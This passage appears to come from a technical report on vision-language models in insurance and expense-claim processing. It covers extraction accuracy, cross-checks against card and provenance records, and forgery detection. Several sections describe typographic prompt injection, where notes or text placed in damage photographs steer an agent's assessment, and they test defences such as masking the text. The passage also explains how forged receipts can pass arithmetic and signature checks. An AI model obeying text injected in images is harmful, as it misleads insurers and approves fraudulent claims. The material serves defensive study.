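Low contrast and moderate blur made little difference. Rotating the picture roughly halved the rate for three models but not for GPT-4o. Heavy blur lowered the rate most, but it would also hide a scratch. An insurer therefore can't rely on poor photographs for protection and shouldn't degrade pictures on purpose.

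These percentages come from tests with harmful requests, and the researchers had switched off the platform's own safety filters for the three commercial models. A photograph of a car also contains much besides text. The percentages therefore don't show how often a note on a bumper would mislead an agent.

In a blog post that lists insurance claims and receipts among the exposed uses, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest flagging pictures as risky if they closely match known injected instructions. An embedding model turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, and the distance between the lists shows how closely the picture matches the text. Attacks succeeded more often at the type sizes where this distance was small, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. The method suits a test picture that contains only the instruction, but if a note fills 2% of a photograph, the distance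 may mostly reflect the car.

### How a model weighs the claimant's story against the picture

Claimants also send text with the photograph, usually an account of the accident. Blur in the photograph increases this text's influence on the agent, because it makes the picture less clear and leaves the text intact.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models a picture and a passage that supported different answers to the same question. They degraded each in turn and found that a simple sum predicted the models' preferences fairly well:

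s = β<sub>T</sub>e<sub>T</sub> + β<sub>V</sub>e<sub>V</sub> + π₀

Here s is the model's preference for the text's answer over the picture's, in log odds. The terms e<sub>T</sub> and e<sub>V</sub> measure how strongly the text and the picture each favour the text's answer when the model has only one of them. The β values are the weights the model gives to text and picture, and π₀ is its preference before it has either.

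Suppose a claimant describes a dent as severe, but the photograph shows a minor one. The model has no prior preference, and it scores the evidence for "severe" as 3 from the description and −2 from the photograph, with weights of 0.6 and 1. The weighted sum is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, which gives "severe" a probability of 45%. If blur halves the photograph's score, the sum becomes 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and the probability rises to 69%, even though the description is the same and the model still gives photographs more weight than text.

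In the experiments, text supplied on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as a clear picture, because it stated the answer directly while the model had to interpret the picture. Two of the models gave more weight to pictures, but strong enough text could still outweigh the pictures. With scanned documents, slight blur made Qwen3.5-4B switch from the picture's answer to the text's.

A claimant controls both the story and the sharpness of the photograph. The software should therefore check sharpness first and ask for a new photograph if necessary, rather than rely on a confidently told story for details the photograph doesn't show clearly. Leaving the story out of the request to assess the damage is safer still.

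A model's answer may also match the story just because the model tends to give that answer anyway. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) swapped the claims made by text and picture, and four models gave the same answer before and after the swap in 28% to 41% of the pairs. A tester should therefore pair a minor dent with a story of severe damage, and a severe dent with a story of minor damage.

### What the car-damage pipeline shows about claimants' words

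In tests for their seven-step car-damage pipeline, Hogale and colleagues found that 92% of reports written from the claimant's account alone described unsupported damage. The figure was 78% for reports written from the photograph alone, and 31% for those written from the photograph with the damage marked and summarised.

The 92% result shows that a model given only a story will write a definite damage report and take the location of the damage from the story. It doesn't show that the model would follow the story over a photograph, because none of the three conditions included both. The study also had no attacker. The photographs came from CarDD, a research collection with no matching claim texts, so the accounts presumably didn't come from the cars' owners. A dishonest claimant would write a story to fit the photograph, which might be harder to catch than one that names the wrong door.

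The 31% is probably optimistic for the working pipeline. In that comparison, people had checked the markings, and the researchers used the same markings to score the reports. The pipeline's own image model is much less precise. It usually found the right area, but its outline and the true one shared more than half of their combined area for only 4% of small damages. The comparison also used a model with 9 billion parameters, while the pipeline uses one with 2 billion.

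The two steps that work without the photograph, coverage and the action plan, should receive the measured damage and not the story. Afterwards, the insurer can still compare the parts mentioned in the story with the parts the model found damaged.

### Assessing the damage twice

Telling the model to be careful is a weak defence against words inside the photograph. Lu and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the model to inspect suspicious text before it answers. The prompt corrected only 19% to 29% of the answers that false text had made wrong, and it made 2% to 13% of the correct answers wrong. Researchers can also switch off the parts of a model that respond to lettering, but *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports only modest gains for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and no significant gain for InternVL3.5. This method also requires access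 to the model's internals.

Changing what misleading text says works better than changing how it looks. In Lu and colleagues' tests on two models, false text cut accuracy from 89% to 57%. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text raised accuracy only to 65%, but removing or replacing its meaning raised it to 87%. Their full method, QuISE, finds text that may affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's original answer. Across four models, this corrected 68% to 75% of the answers that false text had made wrong, and made about 1% of the right answers wrong.

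An insurer can use a simpler version, because it can send doubtful cases to a person:

1. Run OCR on the photograph and ask a vision-language model to list any other writing, since OCR may miss handwriting.
2. Make a copy in which a plain patch in the surrounding colour covers each piece of text. Leave number plates visible in both versions.
3. In separate requests, ask the same questions about the copy and the original: which parts are damaged, in what way, and whether the damage is minor, moderate or severe. Leave the claimant's story out of both.
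4. Compare the answers in ordinary code.
5. If they differ, hold the claim back from automatic payment and show a reviewer both pictures and both answers. If they agree, continue.

For the scratched bumper, the agent might answer "minor scratch" when the estimate is covered and "severe damage" when it is visible. The reviewer would see at once which words had changed the answer.

Fixed questions matter because a model's answers can also vary for no good reason. The small model in the car-damage pipeline gave inconsistent locations for nearly identical crops of the same picture, so two free-text reports would almost always differ somewhere. To measure this variation, the insurer can run the comparison on genuine photographs without misleading text. If the answers differ for 5% of them, 10,000 such photographs will lead to about 500 needless referrals.

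A difference between the two answers doesn't prove fraud, because a garage may circle a small dent and write "hail" beside it, and the writing may help the model find real damage. The answers will also match on a fraudulent claim if the software failed to find the false label, or if the damage itself is fake, as in an AI-generated photograph.

The patch can also hide damage, such as a dent in a van door with a company name painted across it. Software that fills the gap with realistic paintwork is worse, because it may show a smooth door in place of the dent. A plain patch at least makes it clear that part of the image is missing, and the model should be able to answer "cannot tell". For a loose note or a taped estimate, it is best to ask the claimant to remove it and retake the photograph.

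### When the claim depends on the writing

Some of the text in damage photographs is part of the evidence. *RealityBench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks in photographing physical work, includes the pictures a repair shop takes of a damaged car. One picture must show a legible number plate, and another must show the car with a board giving the repair order number and the vehicle identification number. Covering the text would make both pictures useless.

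Deleting text also lowered scores in Lu and colleagues' tests on ordinary questions that require reading, such as what a sign says. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal score. Compared with QuISE, simply deleting the text that seemed to influence the answer left the three open models with 37 to 42 percentage points less of their normal scores.

An insurer can avoid much of this loss by reading the writing and assessing the damage as separate tasks.

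| Writing | Why the claim needs it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Number plate or vehicle identification number | Links the picture to the insured car | Crop it and accept only characters in the expected format |
| Odometer | Gives the mileage, which affects the car's value | Crop it and accept only digits |
| Parcel label or serial number | Identifies the damaged goods | Extract the number and ignore other text |
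| Words on a cracked screen | May show whether the device still works | Leave them visible and send the picture to a person if they affect the decision |
| Repair estimate | Supports the amount claimed | Ask for it as a separate document |

Once the writing is cropped out, the damage assessment no longer depends on it. The writing can still be false, since an odometer reading may be wrong and a claimant can hold a board with any number on it in front of any car. A cracked screen is harder to crop this way because the words and the damage are in the same part of the picture.

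## Checking extracted figures against each other and against outside records

Once the software has read the lunch receipt, code can compare the figures with each other using very little computation. A careful forger can make the sums agree, so the company also needs to check the figures against records that the claimant didn't write.

### Fixed fields and the place of each value

Developers give each field a type and a range of permitted values, and code rejects any value that doesn't fit. The rules for a lunch receipt might look like this.

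| Field | Type | Permitted values | Error the rule can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Calendar date | Up to 90 days before the upload | Day and month swapped |
| Currency | Three-letter code | Currencies the company accepts | A bare "$" with no country |
| Item price | Amount with two decimals | 0.01 to 500.00 | 14.00 read as 1400 |
| Tax | Amount with two decimals | 0% to 25% of the subtotal | The total copied into the tax field |
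| Total | Amount with two decimals | 0.01 to 1,000.00 | 45.36 read as 4536 |
| Receipt number | Letters and digits only | Up to 20 characters | A sentence in place of a number |

These rules accept 46.36 as readily as 45.36. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues at the insurer John Hancock trained a small Qwen model on synthetic bank checks that all had dates in 2024. When they tested it on 400 checks of a different design, it returned 06/05/2024 for every one, a normal-looking date that a format rule would have accepted.

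The model also needs to be allowed to leave any field empty, because it may invent a value if it has to fill every one. Wang and colleagues found that when a receipt had no visible total, models sometimes added up the items themselves. If the model adds correctly, a later check that the items sum to the total will pass, even though the model didn't read that total from the receipt. Models also tended to assume US dollars when a receipt had only a "$".

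The software should record where each value appears on the page, but vision-language models often return values without reliable positions. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore convert dates and numbers to a common form and search the OCR transcript for each value. If a value such as 45.36 is missing from the transcript, the model has probably misread or invented it. If it appears twice, as the total and as the card payment, the label beside each one helps to tell them apart. A reviewer can then see a crop of the right digits instead of searching the page.

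### How often models fill the fields correctly

*JaWildText* (Maeda and Okazaki, 2026) tested 14 open models on 1,151 photographs of Japanese receipts, including creased and tilted ones. The table gives the best score any model reached on each field.

| Field | Best accuracy | Use in later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 92% | Finding duplicates |
| Total | 84% | Payment, arithmetic, card match |
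| Tax | 82% | Arithmetic |
| Date | 81% | Card match, finding duplicates |
| Shop address | 55% | Contacting the merchant |
| Receipt number | 21% | Finding duplicates, merchant's records |
| Shop name | 16% | Card match, contacting the merchant |

The models did worst on the fields that identify a particular sale. Strict scoring and names spread over several lines explain some of the low scores, but a company that searches for an exact shop name or receipt number will still miss many matches.

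Models also have difficulty extracting the prices of individual items. On the mostly English receipts collected by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.74 over all fields but 0.58 on the list of items. GPT-5 scored 0.71 and 0.49, respectively. A small Qwen model trained on such receipts scored 0.65 on the list of items.

A system's average accuracy can hide frequent errors in one field. On 750 synthetic checks, Patel and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 0.97 on amounts and 0.77 on dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 on amounts and 0.47 on dates. Its date score was low mostly because it returned other dates on the check as well as the right one. The five commercial systems got all four fields right on only 15% to 45% of the checks. Better instructions raised GPT-4.1's date accuracy by about two percentage points. Training two Qwen models on about 3,000 similar checks helped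 far more, and they got all four fields right on 88% to 89%. But the smaller Qwen model later gave 400 checks the same date.

Accuracy figures can differ widely for the same kind of document. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) found that GPT-4o got 73% of fields right on invoices from DocILE, a public collection. Two newer models got only 52% to 54% right on the same collection when Jin and colleagues tested them, but that test used a different set of fields and strict matching. Berghaus and colleagues add that public invoices and receipts may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. Several of these models are also old now. A company therefore has to measure its current model on its own documents, field by field.

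### Two readings of one page

Asking the same model to read a document again is a weak check, because a second reading that repeats a mistake can't expose it. Jin and colleagues asked two models five times each about three sets of invoices and order forms. Agreement among the answers separated right values from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The scores were low because the models often returned the same wrong value every time.

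Kumar prompted GPT-4o twice for each invoice, once for the value of a particular field and once for a list of the values that stood out on the page. The first prompt tends to produce invented values for missing fields, while the second tends to miss inconspicuous ones, so a value that appears only in the first reply is suspect. Kumar fed this comparison into a classifier along with OCR confidence, image sharpness and other signs. Of the fields the classifier rated most reliable, 99.1% were correct, but the test had only 267 fields in total, so that figure depends on very few errors.

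Two kinds of software are more likely to make different mistakes. Traditional OCR may confuse similar shapes, but it doesn't replace odd words with likelier ones, as some of the vision-language models that Lee and colleagues tested did. This supports the arrangement described earlier, in which the model gets the page image and code gets the transcript.

Two vision-language models may share an error even if they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong,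 although neither company had announced a connection.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. There are many more ways to misread a total than to pick a wrong option, so two models should agree on a wrong total by chance less often, but both can misread a smudged 5 as a 6.

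Suppose a reader gets the total wrong on 5% of receipts, or 5,000 out of 100,000. If a second reader has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will be wrong on about 250 receipts, and comparing their totals will still catch the ones where they differ. But if the second reader fails on half of the receipts the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong total on 60% of those, 1,500 wrong totals will pass the comparison.

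Jin and colleagues combined four checks into one score: whether the value is legible, whether it appears where it does in similar documents, whether it follows the rules, and whether a second model agrees. In one case, a model returned the print date instead of the issue date with 94% confidence, while the combined score was 8%. With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted fields, the system could accept 49% to 72% of fields without human review.

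That 10% error target is too loose for payment. If a receipt needs four fields and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all four are right on only 66% of receipts. Tightening the target to 5% reduced the share of accepted fields to 28% for the real invoices in DocILE. The target's statistical guarantee also assumes that new documents resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and forged documents may not. The position check works best on familiar layouts, so it suits documents from regular suppliers better than receipts from unfamiliar restaurants.

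If two readings of a figure disagree, the software can read an enlarged crop of the image and then ask a person. Two readings of a forged total will usually agree, because both match the print on the page.

### A forgery with correct arithmetic

Code can make three comparisons on the lunch receipt:

1. The items add up to the subtotal.
2. The subtotal times the tax rate, rounded, equals the tax.
3. The subtotal plus the tax equals the total.

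The table shows what happens if the employee changes only the total, and what happens if they change the second item from 14.00 to 114.00 and recalculate everything below it.

| | Genuine | Total changed | Item changed, rest recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 18.50, 14.00, 9.50 | 18.50, 14.00, 9.50 | 18.50, 114.00, 9.50 |
| Subtotal | 42.00 | 42.00 | 142.00 |
| Tax at 8% | 3.36 | 3.36 | 11.36 |
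| Total | 45.36 | 145.36 | 153.36 |
| All three sums right? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Card record | 45.36 | 45.36 | 45.36 |
| Card record matches? | Yes | No | No |

The second forgery takes one more minute with a calculator, and it passes every internal check. All the figures on the page come from the claimant, so their agreement can't prove that the purchase took place. A completely invented receipt can pass too.

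Honest receipts sometimes fail these checks because some shops include tax in their prices, apply several tax rates or print a discount on a separate line. If a shop rounds the tax on each item, its total tax can differ from the computed figure by up to half a cent per item, so the code should allow a difference of a cent or two. Models read item lists badly, so a failure in the first comparison is often due to a misread price. The third comparison is less prone to this because it needs only three figures. A failed sum can also be a sign that an image generator made the receipt.

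The model should copy the printed figures and leave the calculations to code. If it changes a price so that the items add up to the total, only a comparison with the OCR text is likely to reveal the change.

In tests by Jin and colleagues, rules on format, range and arithmetic added little to the other signs of error, because most wrong values were well formed. The researchers expect such rules to help more on documents with international bank account numbers (IBANs), which contain check digits. To test an IBAN, code moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 to 35 and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. This test catches every single-digit error and all but about one in 97 random numbers. It doesn't show who owns the account, so a fraudster's own IBAN passes.

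### Rules written by models, and comparisons with similar documents

A company can add plausibility rules, such as one requiring that a restaurant was open on the date of the receipt. In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues tested in December 2025 whether language models can write such rules as code. They worked with identity documents, not receipts. One of their example rules requires German driving licences from certain years to be plastic, and another checks that a document's number is unique in the database.

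In one experiment, two open models with 8 billion parameters were trained on the code of an existing verification system, 35 rules written by experts, and examples made by a larger model. The models then turned descriptions of 20 new rules into code, with five attempts at each. In the best result, at one level of difficulty, the code gave exactly the expected output in 30% of attempts, or 50% after an automatic repair of one common mistake. Because the models were given descriptions of the rules, the test didn't measure whether they could think of rules that catch real forgers.

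This is still a sensible way to use a language model, because an expert can review the code before anyone runs it, and nothing the claimant writes can change it. That review is essential because so many attempts failed. The researchers also treat a warning only as a reason for an expert to check the document, since a genuine one may break a rule.

Comparing a document with similar ones can reveal facts that no single page contains. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Innovative Image Fraud Detection with Cross-Sample Anomaly Analysis*, built a system for this at the Chinese payments company Ant Group:

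1. It finds earlier images that resemble the new one in appearance or text.
2. A language model proposes rules for the group, for example that the same account number should always have the same holder.
3. The model tests each rule on past images that are probably genuine and drops any rule they break.
4. The model looks for violations of the remaining rules in the group, then checks its conclusions against the extracted text.

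The third step removes bad rules, such as one requiring every document with the same taxpayer number to show the same tax payment. The system reached an F1 score of 81.9% on 218 images, half of them fraudulent. The researchers estimate that only about one image in a thousand is anomalous in real databases, so a far larger share of the warnings would be false there.

Building the test set gives a better idea of how much expert time the method takes. A language model flagged 4,063 suspicious groups among 400,000 business images, and experts confirmed 558 of them, about one in seven. Each group took an expert at least two minutes to review, which works out to at least 15 minutes or so per confirmed case. That may be worthwhile for an insurer whose average fraudulent claim is in the thousands, but hardly for a company checking $32 lunch receipts. The method also needs other images to compare,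 so it is better at finding batches of forgeries made from one template than a single altered receipt.

### What each outside record can expose

The next table assumes that the restaurant is honest and that its till signs receipts electronically.

| Record | Inflated total | Invented lunch | Real lunch with a friend | Lunch claimed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card transaction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if each payment supports one claim |
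| Restaurant's confirmation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Signed till receipt | Yes | Yes | No | Only with a duplicate search |
| Duplicate search | No | No | No | Yes |
| Signed photograph | No | No | No | No |

If an employee claims a private lunch as a business expense, none of these records will show it. To detect this, the company needs the client's name, a calendar entry or a manager who knows about the meeting.

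### Card transactions and cash

A card record proves which merchant was paid, how much, and with which card. It usually doesn't list the items, so it can't show whether the payment was for lunch or for a gift voucher sold at the same counter.

The company should get the payment record directly from the bank or card issuer, because a screenshot of a personal bank statement is another picture supplied by the claimant. When an employee pays with a personal card, the company also has to look for refunds, because the employee can claim for a flight, cancel it and keep both the refund and the reimbursement.

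The receipt and card record for an honest claim don't always match exactly. If the employee adds a 7.00 tip to a 45.36 bill after the till prints the receipt, the card record shows 52.36. The payment may also appear a day or two later, in another currency or under the restaurant's legal name. Code can first look for a similar amount within a few days and then compare the names loosely. If the receipt shows more than the payment, such as 153.36 against a payment of 45.36, the system should stop the claim so that a person can ask whether the employee paid the rest in cash.

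A purchase paid wholly in cash leaves no card record, and a cash machine withdrawal shows only that the employee had some money. Refusing all cash claims would be unfair where small merchants take nothing else. The company can pay a fixed meal allowance, so that a higher receipt total doesn't increase the payment, or set a low monthly limit for cash claims. With a limit of $25 a month, one employee could take at most $300 a year, compared with $9,000 in the earlier example. For larger cash claims, a person can contact the merchant.

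### Confirmation from a merchant or repairer

A restaurant can look up a sale in its own records, and a garage can say whether it repaired a car. Whoever contacts the business should find its contact details independently, because a forger can print false ones on a receipt. Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues warn in *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting* that AI can also write convincing email threads from supposed suppliers to support a fake invoice. Asking the business for a receipt's total is better than asking whether 153.36 is correct, since a busy employee may agree without checking.

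A merchant's confirmation proves little if the merchant is part of the fraud. A garage may gain from a larger repair bill, like the loss assessors that Aviva reported for inflating claims. For a large repair, the insurer can inspect the car or compare the bill with the supplier's invoice for the parts. Paying the garage directly stops a claimant from keeping money for a repair that never happened, but it doesn't stop the garage from overcharging.

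A ten-minute call costs almost $7 at the earlier rate, so this check suits large claims and random samples. If the merchant has closed or doesn't reply, the claim remains unconfirmed, which doesn't mean it is false. The reviewer can then look for a booking, a delivery record or a photograph of the finished repair.

### Electronic invoices and signed till receipts

With an electronic invoice, the supplier's software sends the figures to the buyer's software as data, so no model has to read them from a picture and risk misreading a figure such as 45.36. Thornton and colleagues list sender authentication and real-time reporting among the safeguards of such systems, and name Peppol, a network for exchanging business documents, as one secure way to send the invoices.

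Authentication shows which account sent the invoice but doesn't prove that anyone delivered the goods. A shell company can send a correctly formatted invoice for goods it never supplied, and a dishonest employee or someone with stolen login details can enter false data. The buyer still has to compare the invoice with the purchase order and delivery record. If there is only a paper invoice, the buyer can compare the bank account on it with the one on file for the supplier. If the account has changed, someone should call the supplier on a known number before paying.

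Some tills add a digital signature to each receipt, often inside a square barcode. The till computes a short fingerprint of data such as the time, receipt number and total, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the data came from that till and haven't changed since.

The software has to read the total from the signed data in the barcode and compare it with the printed total. Otherwise, a forger can change the printed total from 45.36 to 153.36, leave the barcode alone, and still pass the signature check. A valid signature also doesn't show who paid, so an employee could submit a receipt that another customer left on the table.

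Thornton and colleagues describe electronic invoicing as unevenly adopted, especially among small businesses and across borders. Rules on electronic invoices and signed receipts differ between countries and change over time. Before treating a missing signature as suspicious, a company should check the tax authority's rules that applied to that kind of merchant on the date of the sale. Even where the law requires a signature, the barcode that carries it may have faded or fallen outside the photograph, so the company should first ask for a new picture.

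### Searching for duplicates

Submitting one genuine invoice several times is an old fraud that needs no forgery at all. Three kinds of search find different versions of it:

- A fingerprint of the file finds an exact copy.
- A fingerprint of the picture's general pattern of light and dark finds a copy that someone has compressed or slightly cropped.
- A comparison of the extracted fields finds a new photograph of the same receipt.

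The search for duplicates should cover all employees, purchases already paid by company card, and rejected claims. A match may be innocent, because two bus tickets on one day can have the same price, and two colleagues who split a bill may each submit a picture of it and claim half. The software should compare the amounts claimed with the total on the receipt before it treats the second claim as a duplicate.

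Misreadings make field searches less reliable. Suppose one model had the best scores from the Japanese receipts for the date, time and total, and its errors were independent. It would read all three correctly on one photograph 63% of the time, and on both of two photographs 39% of the time. The search should therefore also return receipts that match on two of the three fields, so that a person can compare the pictures.

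A search that finds nothing shows only that the company's archive contains no recognisable copy. A policyholder may have sent the same photograph of a broken watch to another insurer. A company with a new system has little to search at first, so it can load claims from previous years or keep the automatic payment limit low until it has built an archive.

### Signed records of how a photograph was made

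For damage photographs, the outside record may come from the camera. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for records called Content Credentials. According to its *Content Credentials* specification, each record contains statements about the file's origin, its edits and the device that captured it. Software ties these statements to the file and signs them. C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* requires at least one statement on whether someone created the file, for example with a camera or an AI model, or opened an existing file for editing.

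An insurer can check whether a photo's provenance record is intact and whether its signer is on a list of trusted ones. C2PA (2025) stresses that these checks don't establish whether the record's statements are true, and that a record may be incomplete because someone changed the file without updating it. Even a true statement can mislead. If a claimant photographs a printed fake receipt or a screen showing someone else's damaged car, the camera can correctly record that it took a photograph.

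A valid record from a trusted camera is therefore good evidence that the picture wasn't edited later, but it reveals little about the car. To link the picture to the car, the insurer can ask the claimant to take new pictures through its own app, including the number plate and a short code that the app has just displayed. This makes it harder to reuse an old photograph, although it doesn't show when the damage happened. If an AI model generated the picture, according to the record, a person should review the claim.

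Many genuine photographs have no such record, because the camera can't create one or another program has removed it. A missing record is therefore a poor reason to suspect a claimant, and a dishonest claimant can easily remove a record by taking a screenshot. The insurer's own software can also break the link between record and picture by rotating or shrinking the image, so the insurer has to check the original upload before converting it.

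## Detecting forged and AI-generated documents

If an employee paid for lunch in cash and the restaurant has since closed, the picture of the receipt may be the only evidence of the purchase. Image forensics examines a picture for signs that someone altered or fabricated it. The signs depend on how the person made the fake.

| Case | Example | What a detector looks for | Honest explanation for a flag |
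|---|---|---|---|
| Edited document | A genuine receipt with the total changed from 45.36 to 145.36 | A patch whose compression, noise or lettering differs from the rest | A stamp, a highlighter mark or a typed note |
| Generated document | A receipt for a lunch that never took place | Traces of the image generator, wrong sums, impossible addresses | A scanning app that smooths the picture |
| Photograph of a screen | A phone picture of a laptop showing a receipt | Ripples and bands caused by the screen | A receipt that arrived by email |

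One file can fit two rows, since a claimant can photograph a screen that shows an edited receipt.

### What an ordinary edit leaves behind

Many forensic tools rely on JPEG compression. To save a picture as a JPEG, software divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers. It then divides each number by a value from a quantization table and rounds the result, which makes the file smaller but loses detail.

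Saving a picture a second time can leave gaps in its stored values. Suppose a phone stores one of the 64 numbers in steps of 5, so it can only be 0, 5, 10, 15 and so on. An editing program then saves the picture again in steps of 3. The old values round to 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10 steps, while 1, 4, 6 and 9 never occur. A new total typed onto the receipt goes through only the second save, so that part of the picture lacks these gaps.

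Other tools look for a digit copied from elsewhere on the page, or for a patch whose fine noise doesn't match the camera's. TruFor, a general detector for edited pictures, compares noise in this way. DocTamper is a collection of 170,000 edited documents. Its creators used it to train a detector, also called DocTamper here, that uses compression patterns.

These patterns vary much more in real claims than in research collections. Ronfleux-Corail, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *DocQT*, studied files from MAIF, a French insurer that receives over 100,000 claim documents a month. They found 859 quantization tables in 13,455 images, whereas the public collections they examined had between one and six. Training on the insurer's tables reduced false alarms on genuine documents, but only for the detector that takes the table as an input. A company should therefore test a detector on its own files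 and give it the original upload, because the company's conversion may compress the picture again.

People also highlight, annotate and watermark genuine documents, so an edit isn't proof of fraud. Koltsov and colleagues found that their visual detector often raised false alarms on logos, stamps, seals, formulas and blank margins. When they trained it on genuine documents as well as forged ones, the overlap between the areas it marked and the areas that had been altered rose from 0.50 to 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match.

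### AIForge-Doc: one changed number

An AI image editor can redraw a number to match the surrounding type and paper. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, give three reasons why this defeats older tools:

- The editor generates new pixels, so there may be no compression seam around the number.
- It doesn't copy a patch from elsewhere on the page, so a search for duplicates finds nothing.
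- The noise in the new patch closely resembles the noise around it.

Researchers made 4,061 forged receipts and forms by altering one field in each. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for about 90% of the forgeries and Ideogram v2 Edit for the rest. An edit took less than a second and cost about one cent. The altered field covered a median of 0.92% of the image.

Wu and colleagues then tested three detectors on 812 of the forgeries and 812 genuine documents. TruFor had an AUC of 0.751, meaning it gave the forged document the higher score in about 75% of random pairs of one forged and one genuine document. DocTamper's AUC was 0.563. GPT-4o, asked whether anyone had altered a number, had an AUC of 0.509, indistinguishable from guessing.

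AI editing doesn't explain the whole drop from the detectors' earlier scores. TruFor's earlier score came from edited photographs, so both the kind of edit and the kind of picture changed. The test images were PNG files, a format that doesn't round image data as JPEG does. Wu and colleagues left out another detector because it needs JPEG traces. DocTamper also uses these traces, so the format may have lowered DocTamper's score.

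Many of the forgeries also differ from those a dishonest employee would make. In the largest group of receipts, the altered field was usually a telephone number or part of an address. When the researchers changed an amount, they lowered it about half the time. GPT-4o could not catch an altered telephone number by checking the receipt's arithmetic, so its result is weak evidence of how well it detects forged totals.

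TruFor was better at locating alterations than at judging whole documents, with a pixel-level AUC of 0.916. A reviewer may therefore learn more from the area it marks than from its overall score.

Even that may fail if a forger has an AI model redraw the entire picture. In AIForge-Doc, only the altered field was pasted back into the original image. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues report in *TGIF2* that tools for locating edits can work on these patches but struggle when a model has regenerated every pixel. Detectors of generated images can recognise regenerated pictures, but they can't show which part of the content changed.

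### The same test with a newer image model

The successor, *When the Forger Is the Judge* (April 2026), used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Scam AI lists 3,066 forgeries in the collection. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, the forgeries include receipts and business forms in several languages, with altered totals, dates and transaction numbers.

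| Detector | AUC in its developers' own test | AUC on AIForge-Doc, February 2026 | AUC on the successor, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.563 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.509 | Not tested |

TruFor's score fell by much more than chance would explain. DocTamper's small rise could be chance, because the margin of error on its earlier score reached 0.591.

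People correctly judged whether a document was real 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-Image-2 itself classified nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine, and more detailed prompts made its results worse, so a company gains little by asking the model behind an image generator whether a receipt is real. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) gave a similar task to professionals.

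Scam AI released AIForge-Doc and its successor, as well as the receipt collection GPT4o-Receipt. The company sells detectors for forged documents, so it benefits if freely available detectors look weak. But it has published the images, so others can repeat the tests, and researchers elsewhere have found similar weaknesses with different documents.

### GPT4o-Receipt and the sums that don't add up

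A wholly generated receipt has no original part to compare with an altered one. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 935 such receipts and 300 genuine ones. GPT-4o wrote the text of each fake, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 drew the receipt as a photograph.

Five models then judged every picture. Thirty people rated how realistic the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 5, usually in about 14 seconds each. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or less as "fake".

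| Judge | Fakes caught | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 |

(The table keeps the published name for the Claude model, although the listed identifier belongs to Sonnet 4.6.)

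F1 is misleading here because three-quarters of the receipts were fake. A program that always answered "fake" would score 0.862, slightly more than the people did, and Grok answered "fake" almost every time.

People's detection and false-alarm rates depend heavily on the rating cut-off. Counting only ratings of 1 or 2 as "fake" would have caught 48.5% of the fakes with 6% false alarms, while counting everything up to 4 would have caught 93.1% with 30.7% false alarms. People did see a difference, rating the fakes 2.60 on average and the genuine receipts 4.47. This is consistent with the chance-level result for GPT-Image-2, since those forgeries came from a newer model and altered only part of a document.

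Zhang and colleagues conclude that wrong arithmetic was the main clue that a receipt was AI-generated. The image model drew numbers as shapes without calculating them, so a receipt might list items that add up to 24.74 but show a subtotal of 24.99. Claude reported arithmetic errors on 97.2% of the generated receipts and Gemini on 85.9%. The people had to judge only appearance, so they had little chance of noticing these errors.

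However, these percentages come from the models' own reports, and nobody checked the sums independently. Llama reported wrong sums on only 10.4% of the same pictures. Grok reported them on 96%, but it also classified nearly every genuine receipt as fake. The published rates cover only the generated receipts, so they don't show how often each model reported a correct sum as wrong on a genuine receipt, which can happen when a model misreads an item price.

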